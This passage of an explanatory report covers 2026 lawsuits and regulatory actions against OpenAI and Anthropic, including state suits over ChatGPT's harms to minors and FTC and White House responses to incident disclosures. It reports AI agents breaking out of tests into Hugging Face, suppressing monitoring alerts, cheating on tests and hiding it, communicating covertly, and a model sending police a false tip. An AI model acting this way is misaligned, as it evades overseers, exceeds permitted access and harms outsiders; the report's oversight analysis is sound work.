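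The attorneys general complained that bidders in the sale had received details of the company's safety failures that the court had not. Such disclosure would be normal, since a buyer wants to know what lawsuits it might face, but it means that a losing bidder may have learned more about the app's failures than the judge deciding the app's future.

Kentucky still holds copies of Character.AI's documents, and the bankruptcy doesn't require the state to return them. If the new owner deletes old chats and the staff leave, those copies could become one of the better surviving records of what went wrong. Kentucky law bars the attorney general from publishing them except as required for law enforcement in the public interest.

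## State lawsuits against OpenAI

By early December 2026, twelve states had sued OpenAI. Their complaints are among the most detailed accounts of AI incidents that American governments have published, though lawyers wrote them to win cases.

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, on June 1. Eight more followed on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, according to the Associated Press's *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix link to one complaint from each of the eight. Counts of nine probably include Florida. Texas sued on October 23, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. California sued on November 16 and Oregon on November 17.

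### From a criminal investigation to a $2 billion claim

Florida attorney general James Uthmeier opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026. It concerns a shooting at Florida State University a year earlier that killed two people and injured six others. Prosecutors had reviewed the accused gunman's conversations with ChatGPT, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026).

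The Florida Attorney General (2026) then filed an 83-page civil complaint accusing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of unfair and deceptive practices, negligence, selling a defective product and creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the health or safety of a whole community. In September, Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing any model without independent safeguards and approval, and from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida. The court does not appear to have ruled on the request by early December.

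The October suits also combine consumer protection and public nuisance claims. The eight states want courts to stop OpenAI from building self-improving models until it can make sure that such systems share human values, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). A state judge would have to decide what counts as sharing human values, which AI researchers call alignment and still argue about.

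Oregon attorney general Dan Rayfield is suing OpenAI for at least $2.035 billion, according to the Oregon Attorney General's *AG takes action against Open AI* (2026). Infobae's *Oregón demanda a OpenAI por USD 2.035 millones y acusa al chatbot* (2026) reports that he based the sum on the number of Oregon minors who use ChatGPT or have access to it, so it measures exposure and gives little indication of how many children were harmed. Rayfield said that no specific incident in Oregon had led him to sue, according to KLCC's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). He was responding to incidents elsewhere in the country and to his office's concern that technology was outpacing consumer protection.

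### Thirteen users in Florida's complaint

Uthmeier links thirteen named ChatGPT users to deaths, attacks or delusions. His footnotes cite private lawsuits for three of these cases and news reports for five. The other five have no footnote.

No footnote in Florida's complaint cites a record that the state obtained from OpenAI. Prosecutors had read the chats of the suspect in the university shooting, but Uthmeier quotes them from a lawsuit by a victim's widow. He may have kept the evidence from the criminal investigation out of the civil case to protect it. The state pleads "upon personal knowledge" only about OpenAI's public statements. It pleads everything else "upon information and belief", the usual legal phrase for allegations that a party believes but cannot confirm firsthand.

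The later suits draw on a similar mix of sources, although California also had information from OpenAI itself:

| Allegation | State | Where the state got it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT helped a suicidal teenager hide his injuries | Florida | The family's lawsuit |
| ChatGPT answered a gunman's questions before a shooting | Florida | A widow's lawsuit |
| Altman misled OpenAI's board about safety | Florida | Magazine interviews, a podcast and court testimony |
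| OpenAI knew by 2023 that its model could give advice on crimes | Florida | OpenAI's technical report |
| Young people rely on ChatGPT too much | Oregon | A remark by Altman |
| ChatGPT for Teens offered no help in a quarter of crisis tests | Oregon | Common Sense Media |
| OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times | California | OpenAI's answers to the attorney general |

State complaints can describe the same incident differently. Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, at sixteen, and his family sued OpenAI that August. Florida and Oregon both allege that ChatGPT helped him conceal injuries and discouraged him from leaving a sign that might have led someone to stop him. But Florida alleges that ChatGPT wrote Raine's suicide note, while Oregon alleges only that it offered to help write one, according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites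 Chilling Chats* (2026). The states also quote different parts of ChatGPT's last message to Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, and only Oregon includes the words "i love you". The full conversations would show what ChatGPT wrote in both cases.

A safety engineer would want to know which model each person used, which safeguards were active and what OpenAI's monitoring had detected. Uthmeier names the model for five of the thirteen people, and all five used GPT-4o. He alleges that OpenAI gave that model one week of safety evaluation so that it could launch a day before a rival from Google. These details are a useful lead because they connect several incidents to one release and to a decision that investigators can check. The complaint contains almost nothing about what OpenAI's monitoring detected.

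Like the FTC's complaint counts, a state lawsuit cannot show how common the harm is. Lawyers choose the worst facts they can find. In Florida's complaint, some of those facts may concern other companies' products. Uthmeier quotes a chatbot that cheerfully encouraged a trip to the woods after a researcher, posing as a teenage girl, said she was hearing voices. He does not name the chatbot, and the article he cites is about AI companions in general.

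The families' lawsuits had already made most of these conversations public, but each new state complaint repeats them alongside the names. Relatives who gave their lawyers a dead child's chats have no say in which lines a state will quote.

### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, a shooter killed five children and a teacher at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School in British Columbia. Florida counts nine dead, which may include people who died elsewhere. Uthmeier alleges that the accused, Jesse Van Rootselaar, had "extensive conversations" with ChatGPT before the killings, and that the model was again GPT-4o.

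He does not allege that OpenAI had any warning. Months before he sued, however, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had flagged Van Rootselaar's account in 2025 and had not told the police about the threats, according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* (2026). Rayfield's complaint also links ChatGPT to the attack. British Columbia has also sued OpenAI, and AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) describes the allegation that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT.

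After the attack, OpenAI agreed to new policies on how it works with Canadian law enforcement. These policies may help in future cases, but they do not settle whether the 2025 messages were alarming enough to justify calling the police.

If the newspaper's account is right, OpenAI had a record of the danger before anyone was hurt. A consumer complaint was unlikely to reveal it, since the company and the user may have been the only ones who knew about the conversations. To judge OpenAI's decision fairly, an investigator would need the flagged messages, the reviewers' notes, the company's threshold for contacting police and the number of similar accounts. Suppose a company flags 5,000 accounts for violent talk in a year and one of those users attacks someone. Reporting every flagged account to the police would have identified that user, but also 4,999 people who attacked nobody. Only the company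 can supply the real figures, and none of the states' published allegations contains them.

### The tests of ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. Common Sense Media, the nonprofit whose research Kentucky used against Character.AI, published a risk assessment on October 7 that called the product an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18. Rayfield cited the tests in his complaint less than six weeks later. By comparison, the FTC had gone more than a year without publishing anything from its chatbot study.

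The testers wrote 390 prompts about mental health, and three child psychiatrists judged that 201 of them called for a crisis response. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* compares the answers with those that young people received before August:

| Response to the 201 crisis prompts | Before August | ChatGPT for Teens |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a hotline number | 33% | 23% |
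| Mentioned a specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Suggested involving a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

Oregon's complaint, as Freedom Bunker quotes it, uses a stricter measure. It says the teen version offered no hotline, named professional or general medical help in response to 25 percent of the crisis prompts. A plaintiff has little reason to emphasize the third row of the table, where the new version did better.

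In a separate test, the group linked a dozen teen accounts to parents' accounts and then wrote about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. ChatGPT did not alert the parents. OpenAI had said that its employees review flagged messages first and that it aims to notify parents within an hour.

OpenAI told Engadget that the tests did not accurately reflect how its safeguards work in practice. It said alerts may take a few hours to start after a parent links an account, so the group may have finished most of its testing before the parental controls were fully active. It also said a technical problem may have delayed messages.

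The delay could explain the missing alerts, though a parent who links the accounts on the night of a crisis would face it too. It is a weaker explanation for the missing hotline referrals, because a chatbot can recommend a hotline whether or not a parent's account is connected. OpenAI's server logs should show when the controls took effect for each test account, and Oregon could demand them in a lawsuit. The testers would also be hard to dismiss as hostile, since the OpenAI Foundation partly funds their institute.

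These tests, like the journalists' tests of Character.AI, cannot show how many real teenagers went without help. But unlike the thirteen cases in Florida, they have a denominator, and anyone with the prompts could repeat them on a newer version.

### Safety disclosures as evidence of knowledge

Florida can collect up to $10,000 per violation only if the violation was wilful, meaning the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. A company's published research helps prove this. Uthmeier quotes OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which warned that the model might give advice on committing crimes when given unsafe input, and concludes that OpenAI has known of the danger for years. He also treats OpenAI's April 2025 post on GPT-4o's flattery as an admission.

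Executives' candid remarks serve the same purpose. Altman said that people rely on ChatGPT too much and that some young people could not make a decision without it, adding, "That feels really bad to me." Rayfield quoted him in Oregon's complaint. In his September motion, Uthmeier cited Altman's calls for the industry to slow down as grounds for an injunction, writing that OpenAI's leaders had asked the government "to tie them to the mast".

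OpenAI can argue that it did not hide the risk, because it published a warning. That defence is stronger against a charge of concealment than against one of misleading advertising. Few parents read technical reports, and Uthmeier alleges that OpenAI's advertisements never mention that ChatGPT can be wrong.

The states also use disclosures about incidents that involved no consumer. In the October complaints, they cite reported cybersecurity incidents among their concerns about how OpenAI manages risk, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). A break-in at another company is more useful as evidence that OpenAI's safety assurances were unreliable, since it does not show that ChatGPT harmed anyone in Arkansas or Idaho. It also helps to justify the request for limits on self-improving models.

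California attorney general Rob Bonta built most of his case this way. His suit concerns the agents that escaped from OpenAI's tests and broke into Hugging Face. He cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts, and its finding a month later that more capable models are harder to supervise, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Bonta also alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is more than the company had disclosed publicly, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). His office's inquiries therefore produced new information, and he used it in the lawsuit against OpenAI within weeks.

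Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his inquiry by withholding information. He writes that the company answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed the office several times. If Bonta is right, both what OpenAI disclosed and what it withheld hurt the company. Full answers might have spared it the obstruction accusation, but they would also have given the state more material for the accusations based on its disclosures.

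### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI has mostly answered the states through its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri. The company denies responsibility for the Florida shooting and describes ChatGPT as a general-purpose tool that hundreds of millions of people use for legitimate purposes. On teenagers, it points to parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections, and says it will keep improving them. Pusateri said the California suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He also pointed to the technical report and the independent report that OpenAI published after the Hugging Face break-in.

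After Oregon sued, Pusateri said OpenAI wanted policies for the whole industry "and not just one company". Legal Reader's *Oregon Sues OpenAI for Endangering Child and Misleading Parents* notes that the statement did not directly address the allegation that OpenAI had knowingly endangered children. Press statements rarely go into such detail, and the company has more reason to answer fully in court.

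The argument about general-purpose tools has some force if a gunman asks when a building is busy, because a student planning an event might ask much the same question. The argument is weaker where a user had repeatedly told the chatbot that he meant to die. The states will also have to prove that ChatGPT's answers contributed to what happened. For its product defect claims, Florida will also have to persuade the court that a chatbot is legally a product.

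No public ruling has yet tested these arguments in the state cases, so each complaint remains one side's account.

### What the courts can bring out

Once a case gets past the early motions, discovery begins. Each side can demand the other's documents, send it written questions and examine its employees under oath, and a judge can punish a side that refuses. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, Myrow (2026) reports that Stanford law professor Daniel Ho sees two possible benefits from the suit. A judge could order OpenAI to monitor its agents better, and discovery could produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened".

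Florida's complaint already contains evidence of this kind, taken from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which was at trial in May 2026. Uthmeier quotes from the personal diary that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had to read to the jury, and from a former director's testimony about a "toxic culture of lying". Musk's suit concerned OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a for-profit business, but it gave the public a closer view of the company's leadership than the states' subpoenas had.

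Lawsuits take a long time. Florida sued more than thirteen months after the university shooting, and discovery could add years. The criminal investigation may slow the lawsuit further, because witnesses who fear prosecution can refuse to testify. Few people may still use GPT-4o by the time a court examines it in detail.

Much of what the states obtain may also remain secret. Judges often approve protective orders, which let a company mark documents as confidential and restrict who may read them. The public might then see little of the evidence, as happened with Kentucky's evidence about Character.AI.

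A large penalty is not certain either. California has named two OpenAI entities as defendants and seeks $2,500 from each for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the two would owe a total of $400,000. They would owe far more if it counted a violation for every person OpenAI's statements had misled. Either way, an order to change how the company tests its models would probably matter more to safety.

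A settlement with OpenAI might resemble Meta's recent agreements with the states. Meta is paying Oregon $125 million and must limit how long children can use Instagram and Facebook each day, block their access overnight and stop notifications during school hours. Rayfield's summary of the deal mentions no duty to publish internal research or report later harm. Bernard and Hendrix note that many of the October claims against OpenAI are similar to those against Meta. Engadget's *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety* suggests that the Meta deals have encouraged attorneys general to press OpenAI for concessions.

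OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives it a reason to settle early. None of the orders that Uthmeier requested in June would require the company to report future incidents to Florida. If the states settle before discovery on terms like Meta's, teenagers may get a safer ChatGPT, but the full record of its responses to the thirteen people in Florida's complaint could stay with OpenAI and the families.

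## The FTC's 2026 demands to OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC's 20-page demand to OpenAI in July 2023 was mostly about what ChatGPT and the company had said. The agency asked about complaints that ChatGPT had made false or harmful statements about real people, and about what OpenAI had done to prevent such statements. According to the law firm FKKS, the agency also requested OpenAI's advertisements, public claims about accuracy, disclosures of risks and limits, and any research on how well consumers understood its products. FTC lawyers could then compare customers' complaints with what OpenAI had told customers.

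The public never learned what that comparison showed. The FTC does not appear to have brought charges, reached a settlement, or announced that it closed the investigation. If someone reported a false statement to OpenAI in 2023, that report may therefore have reached the government without helping anyone outside it.

In 2026 the FTC turned its attention to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. It sent longer demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

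### When the investigation began

An FTC official confirmed the new investigation on September 30, 2026. Technology executives had signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House the day before (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*).

Officials say the FTC's interest came before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but not all of them say the investigation had already begun. In Reuters' first report, carried by CNA, a source said FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had launched the investigation before the break-in. In a later version, BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), a senior official said only that Ferguson already had concerns about the companies and that the break-in made the issue more urgent. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) also puts the launch before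 the break-in.

The break-in lasted from July 9 to 13, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. By July 22 the press was reporting that OpenAI's models were responsible, as in the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (2026). CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* dates the start of the FTC's investigation to the summer. If these accounts are all right, the investigation began in June or early July. The FTC has published nothing confirming the date.

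The order of events affects what other companies should learn from the case. If the officials are right, OpenAI's disclosure of the break-in did not cause the investigation but probably sped it up.

*The Wall Street Journal*'s source gave a reason unrelated to agents. According to Inc. Russia, which relays the newspaper's report, FTC staff noticed over the summer that AI executives were saying, in public and in private, that their technology could lead to human extinction. The agency wanted to know whether the companies had misled consumers about possible harm. On that theory, an executive's frank warning becomes evidence against a company that advertises its product as safe, much as Altman's remarks did in the state lawsuits.

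### Documents, then executives

On October 14 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). The agency asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. In a deception case, the marketing materials and privacy policies would show what the companies promised, and the incident records would help show whether the promises were true and what the companies knew.

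The FTC has not published the demands, so outsiders cannot tell whether it defined an incident as broadly as it defined a "Negative Impact" in its 2025 study, or asked only about events already in the news.

Twelve days later, on October 26, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An FTC spokesperson confirmed this to The Hill but did not confirm a similar demand to OpenAI's leaders, according to UA.News' *US FTC demands testimony from Anthropic executives*. Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives* reports that people at other AI companies, which the agency did not name, also received demands. A source had said earlier that the FTC planned to question top executives at both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

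In this kind of testimony, FTC lawyers question a witness under oath, usually with the witness's own lawyer present. They can follow up an evasive answer at once, which they cannot do with a written reply that a legal team has spent weeks drafting. But twelve days after the first demands, FTC staff probably had few of the documents they would need to work out what to ask. The agency has not said which executives must testify or when.

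Also on October 26, Anthropic published its filing to sell shares. The company warned investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design, and that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny. It listed cyberattacks, biological weapons and mass surveillance among the risks of its technology. Securities law pushes companies to disclose such risks candidly, and FTC staff can compare the filing with the marketing materials they demanded.

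OpenAI said it would work constructively with the FTC. As of early December 2026, the agency does not appear to have charged either company, and neither company's answers are public. The European Commission asked both companies in October about their incidents, was assessing their replies, and might open formal investigations in December or January, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*.

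### The incidents behind the demands

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face is the most serious incident the companies have disclosed. Chris Painter, president of METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave the Senate the clearest account of its scale. He testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation and that about 700 of them took part in compromising Hugging Face (Liu 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

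Anthropic's incidents were smaller and odder. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one in which a model was meant to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model used the real form on a State Department website.

| Incident | When | Who was affected | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | July 9–13 | A company that hosts AI models | TechSpot |
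| OpenAI's models interacted unexpectedly with government websites | Disclosed in late September | Securities and Exchange Commission, Census Bureau | Keith |
| Claude attacked outside systems during tests | Summer | Three organisations | Newsit |
| An Anthropic model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications | May and August | State Department | Hoefer |
| An Anthropic model sent the police a false homicide tip | July | Philadelphia police | Hoefer |

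The consequences varied widely. OpenAI said its models had reached only public information on the two agencies' websites. The State Department processed none of the visa applications and said its systems had not been breached. These two cases were more like near misses than like the attack on Hugging Face, and consumers were unlikely to complain about either.

The Philadelphia case shows why a duty to report quickly may not be enough. Anthropic's model sent the tip in July, the company detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. The police criticised a delay of roughly two months, but for most of that time Anthropic did not know about the incident and so could not have reported it. An enforcer with access to the company's records could ask why its monitoring missed the tip for so long.

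Companies also disclosed less than others found out. Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had used a German-language wiki and more than ten other websites for unauthorised communication, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*. By then, Meta had reported a breach of its own. Senator Andy Kim said at the September hearing that he worried many incidents may never become public.

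### Victims who are not customers

The FTC Act protects consumers, so it is unclear whether it applies to a test that goes wrong. Hugging Face was not using ChatGPT when OpenAI's agents attacked it, and the Philadelphia police had not asked Claude for tips.

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent escapes from a security test into a small clinic's booking system and cancels forty appointments. Neither the clinic nor its patients have ever bought anything from the AI company.

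The patients' relationship with the company hardly matters in a deception case. The FTC would ask whether the company misled its customers, perhaps by advertising that it tests its models safely. The company would reply that the claim was not material, because someone choosing a chatbot to help with emails does not ask how the developer isolates its tests. That reply is weaker if the customer is a hospital that plans to give an agent access to patient records, and weaker still if the company made safety a selling point.

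An unfairness claim fits the patients better, because they suffered an injury they could not have avoided and the test does not require them to be customers. In 2010 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's case against the operator of Qchex, a website for creating cheques that fraudsters had used to draw on strangers' bank accounts. The court counted the account holders as injured consumers even though they had never dealt with the website.

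The company would then argue that security tests benefit everyone by finding dangerous abilities before release. The FTC could answer that a properly isolated test brings the same benefit without the cancelled appointments. *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) supports that answer, arguing that the recent failures came from faulty test environments and that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented them.

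The real victims are harder to classify as consumers under the law than the invented patients. The FTC has sometimes treated small businesses as consumers, but Hugging Face, which Nvidia is buying for nearly $13 billion, is not a small business. The State Department and the Philadelphia police are not consumers in any ordinary sense. To bring an unfairness case, the agency would probably have to show that the incidents indirectly harmed, or were likely to harm, individuals, such as people whose data Hugging Face held.

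Ferguson has spoken more about who is responsible for what agents do than about these legal elements. In September he suggested that when a cybersecurity test ends in a hack, the developers who instructed the agents should be liable for the harm. At a Reuters event he said that product liability and consumer protection law had adapted to new technology since the eighteenth century, and that the people who build and use agents must answer for what the agents do. According to Infobae, he also told Reuters that reviews of the logs showed the systems following instructions, not acting on their own.

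Painter's evidence to senators complicates that last remark. He said the agents had worked out ways to cheat on their tests and then spent days trying to hide it, which OpenAI presumably did not instruct them to do. Both descriptions can be partly true, since agents given a hacking task may carry it out in places and ways that nobody intended. The difference may matter little for liability, because a company that gives thousands of agents a hacking task has good reason to expect hacking.

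Other laws may suit the victims better. Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm said at the same hearing that negligence and product liability claims might apply, along with federal and state laws against unfair or deceptive practices. He told Liu that without a clearer statute there would be "a lot of confusing case law". The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, which does not require anyone to be a consumer. The group sought an order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI called the suit meritless.

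The FTC can demand records about the break-in even if it could not win a case over the break-in itself. It needs only a possible violation to investigate, and OpenAI's safety claims to its paying customers are one.

### METR as a possible witness

After the break-in, OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, work on its premises for six days. OpenAI did not pay them, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*. Their August 26 report gave outsiders the first detailed view of how the agents had coordinated.

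The terms limited what the three could establish. They looked mainly at July 7 to 13 and did not review OpenAI's own investigation, earlier incidents in training or a later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure. In a statement reproduced by beSpacific (2026), they said that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. They did not determine when OpenAI learned of the unauthorised behaviour. That date is among the facts an enforcer would most want, because it would show whether OpenAI let the tests continue after it knew.

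Senator Josh Hawley, who opened his own investigation in September, complained that OpenAI had redacted many important details and that the researchers could not question the model most involved in the attack. He told Altman that the public knew only what OpenAI had disclosed and let its "partner auditors" examine, according to Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step*.

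METR's position is delicate because it also works with OpenAI's competitors. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of several companies, METR wrote that it had tried not to invite comparisons between them on capabilities or safety. A reader's comment on the report points to a footnote acknowledging that companies could leave the process silently and that METR set a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. METR may therefore hold comparisons it chose not to publish that the FTC would find useful.

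On September 30 a senior FTC official told Reuters that the agency planned to demand information and testimony from METR, Anthropic and OpenAI. The FTC can send a civil investigative demand to anyone who may have relevant information. According to Inc. Russia, *The Wall Street Journal* described METR as a source of information, though some headlines made it sound like a suspect.

No public evidence shows that the FTC has served a demand on METR. The agency confirmed only the October 14 demands to Anthropic and OpenAI, and said that demands to third parties would follow. In late October it mentioned people at other AI companies without naming them. It could have questioned METR since then without announcing it.

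METR does not appear to have commented on the plan. As of late November, the list of updates on its website included none about the FTC. Painter testified to the Senate the day the plan became public. In his written statement, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), he urged that policymakers have reliable, factual information about AI systems' behaviour. According to Krishnan's *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (2026), he also asked companies and the federal government to tell the public more about incidents. Asking for more disclosure is different from endorsing a demand for his own organisation's notes.

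### Does a demand to the evaluator silence the company?

Suppose a company lets three researchers read its logs for a week. They publish a redacted thirty-page report, but their private notes include an engineer's remark that the team had seen warning signs a month earlier. If the FTC demands the notes, the researchers' confidentiality agreement with the company will generally not excuse them from complying. Next time, the company's lawyer may allow only two days, forbid note-taking, or have a law firm hire the researchers so that the company can claim legal privilege over their work, though the safest advice would be to invite no researchers at all.

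Hoefer makes a broader version of this argument about incident reports. A candid report describes what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew. Those facts help others prevent the next incident, but they are equally useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor trying to prove what the company knew. A company grants voluntary access only if it expects to gain more than it loses, and a demand to METR would change that calculation for every developer that works with it.

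The reply is that a report is different from the event it describes. If letting METR in protected a company from investigation, a company that had caused serious damage could negotiate friendly terms, publish a redacted summary and avoid legal consequences. Hugging Face, which did nothing wrong, would lose any help from an enforcer. Even a rule that protected METR's notes would still have to let the FTC investigate the break-in using other evidence.

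Arnold and Llerena, cited earlier on voluntary reporting, say that no agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate such an incident, and that, as far as they know, the only people who examined this one did so with OpenAI's consent, according to Common Dreams. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and work with outside experts such as METR. Their argument supports compulsory powers, but not clearly the FTC's, since the agency may lack the engineers to interpret the logs.

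The disagreement is narrow because the FTC can get the company's logs and emails from the company itself, and its October demands already cover records of safety incidents. METR's notes would add the researchers' impressions and perhaps some material that the company had since lost or altered. Unless the FTC suspects the company of hiding records, demanding the notes would gain it little and might prevent the next outside investigation. Asking METR for technical help would probably carry less risk.

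There is little evidence so far that the FTC has discouraged disclosure. On October 20 and November 5, METR published reviews of parts of Anthropic's August risk report. On October 22, it described a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, in which one of its employees and a Redwood researcher found several weaknesses. All three publications came after the FTC's plan became known, but METR may have arranged the access and done much of the work earlier. A better test will be whether companies give METR access to incidents in 2027, for how long, and with what redactions.

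Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false police tip in October, when it already knew the FTC was investigating. This is weak evidence against the fear that companies would stop disclosing incidents. The State Department and the police had their own records of these incidents, and a company preparing to sell shares has strong reasons to disclose bad news before investors find it elsewhere.

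Signs of reluctance to share information are just as hard to interpret. According to Infobae, Ars Technica noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had delayed telling the government about some incidents. The delays may reflect fear of enforcement, slow detection or ordinary caution about publicity. OpenAI's account of its agents' activity also had gaps, which Reuters partly filled. Some of these gaps predate the announcement of the FTC's investigation, so they cannot be a response to it.

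The argument that enforcers need compulsory powers is better supported. California's attorney general says the state's inquiry obtained more information from OpenAI than the company had made public, though he also accuses it of withholding information. Compulsory powers can produce facts that companies leave out of voluntary disclosures, but they don't guarantee full disclosure.

*Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public*, a commentary written before the FTC's investigation became public, argues that outsiders know about OpenAI's internal failures only because the agents hacked Hugging Face. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's systems, no victim would have called the FBI, and METR and the FTC might not have known to ask. METR had proposed a partial remedy in July. According to The Decoder, it wanted companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious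 ones to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers. Companies would still decide who could investigate under this plan.

### What the White House requires

On October 4, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials who coordinate federal AI policy. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads it alongside Ferguson and two others, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*. Within days, the group told developers to report any incident with their models at once and to repair the damage quickly. It called this a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*.

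The group worded this as a requirement, as some press accounts reported, but its legal force is unclear. The reported statement gave no means of checking compliance and no penalty. When the group first met formally, in mid-October, it asked Emil Michael, the defence official responsible for research and engineering, to design a reporting process. On October 17 Clayton was still describing that process as a goal and gave the visa applications as a reason to consider mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. His comments suggest that reporting was not yet an enforceable duty.

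Senator Mark Warner said nobody yet knew what authority Clayton's role carried. The group has 120 days from its creation, until about February 1, 2027, to send Trump its recommendations. Until then, a company that ignores the instruction to report faces no published penalty, but it risks the administration's displeasure, which may be a strong incentive to comply.

In mid-October, three federal agencies published separate guidance on testing and training AI agents that is more precise but voluntary. It defines a control incident as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. It also covers near misses, so a company could report an escape that its engineers stopped in time. The companies can share such reports with the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency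 CISA, none of which enforces consumer protection law.

Ferguson's view of the logs creates a problem for that definition. If agents that hack outsiders are following instructions, their developer is easier to blame, but the hacking may not count as a control incident. A company could then tell NIST that it had nothing to report because the agent was following instructions, and tell the FTC that it was not responsible because the agent had exceeded them. Someone would need both statements to see the contradiction.

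Ferguson might be that person, since he sits on the White House group and chairs the FTC. The companies have to consider this possibility before they report. No public account of the instruction mentions a limit on using reports for enforcement, so a company that told the group about an incident in confidence could not be sure the FTC would never ask about it.

Even with a binding reporting duty, the FTC would still have much of its work to do. Reports about agents that escape their tests would not cover a chatbot that encourages a teenager's eating disorder, or an advertisement that exaggerates a product's safety. The FTC can also ask about incidents from before October and about those that a company chose not to report. Its next civil investigative demand might even yield more detailed records of a company's mistakes if the company follows the new guidance, which calls on companies to preserve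 evidence, keep logs that are hard to alter, investigate root causes and write reports afterwards.

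## Laws and orders that require reports to an enforcer

All fifty states require a company that loses its customers' personal data to tell the people affected, and most also require it to notify the attorney general or another state agency. Enforcers therefore have long experience with mandatory reports of data breaches, while similar duties to report AI incidents are only starting to exist.

### Data breach notices

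California's breach law took effect in 2003, and other states copied it. It applies when someone acquires unencrypted personal information without authorisation. Since January 2026 a company has generally had 30 days from discovering a breach to notify residents. If it has to notify more than 500 of them, it must send the attorney general a sample of the letter within another 15 days, and the attorney general posts the letters online. Because companies write these letters for customers, they rarely explain in detail how the intruder got in or which warnings they missed.

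In Washington State, a company that has to notify more than 500 residents of a data breach must also tell the attorney general within 30 days how many people were affected, what kinds of information were exposed, when the breach happened, when the company found it and what it did to contain it. The company must update the notice if it learns more. The attorney general's 2024 report counted about 280 breaches and more than 11 million notices to residents. The state has about 8 million people, and some received several notices. Unlike complaint counts, these figures include people who never noticed anything wrong.

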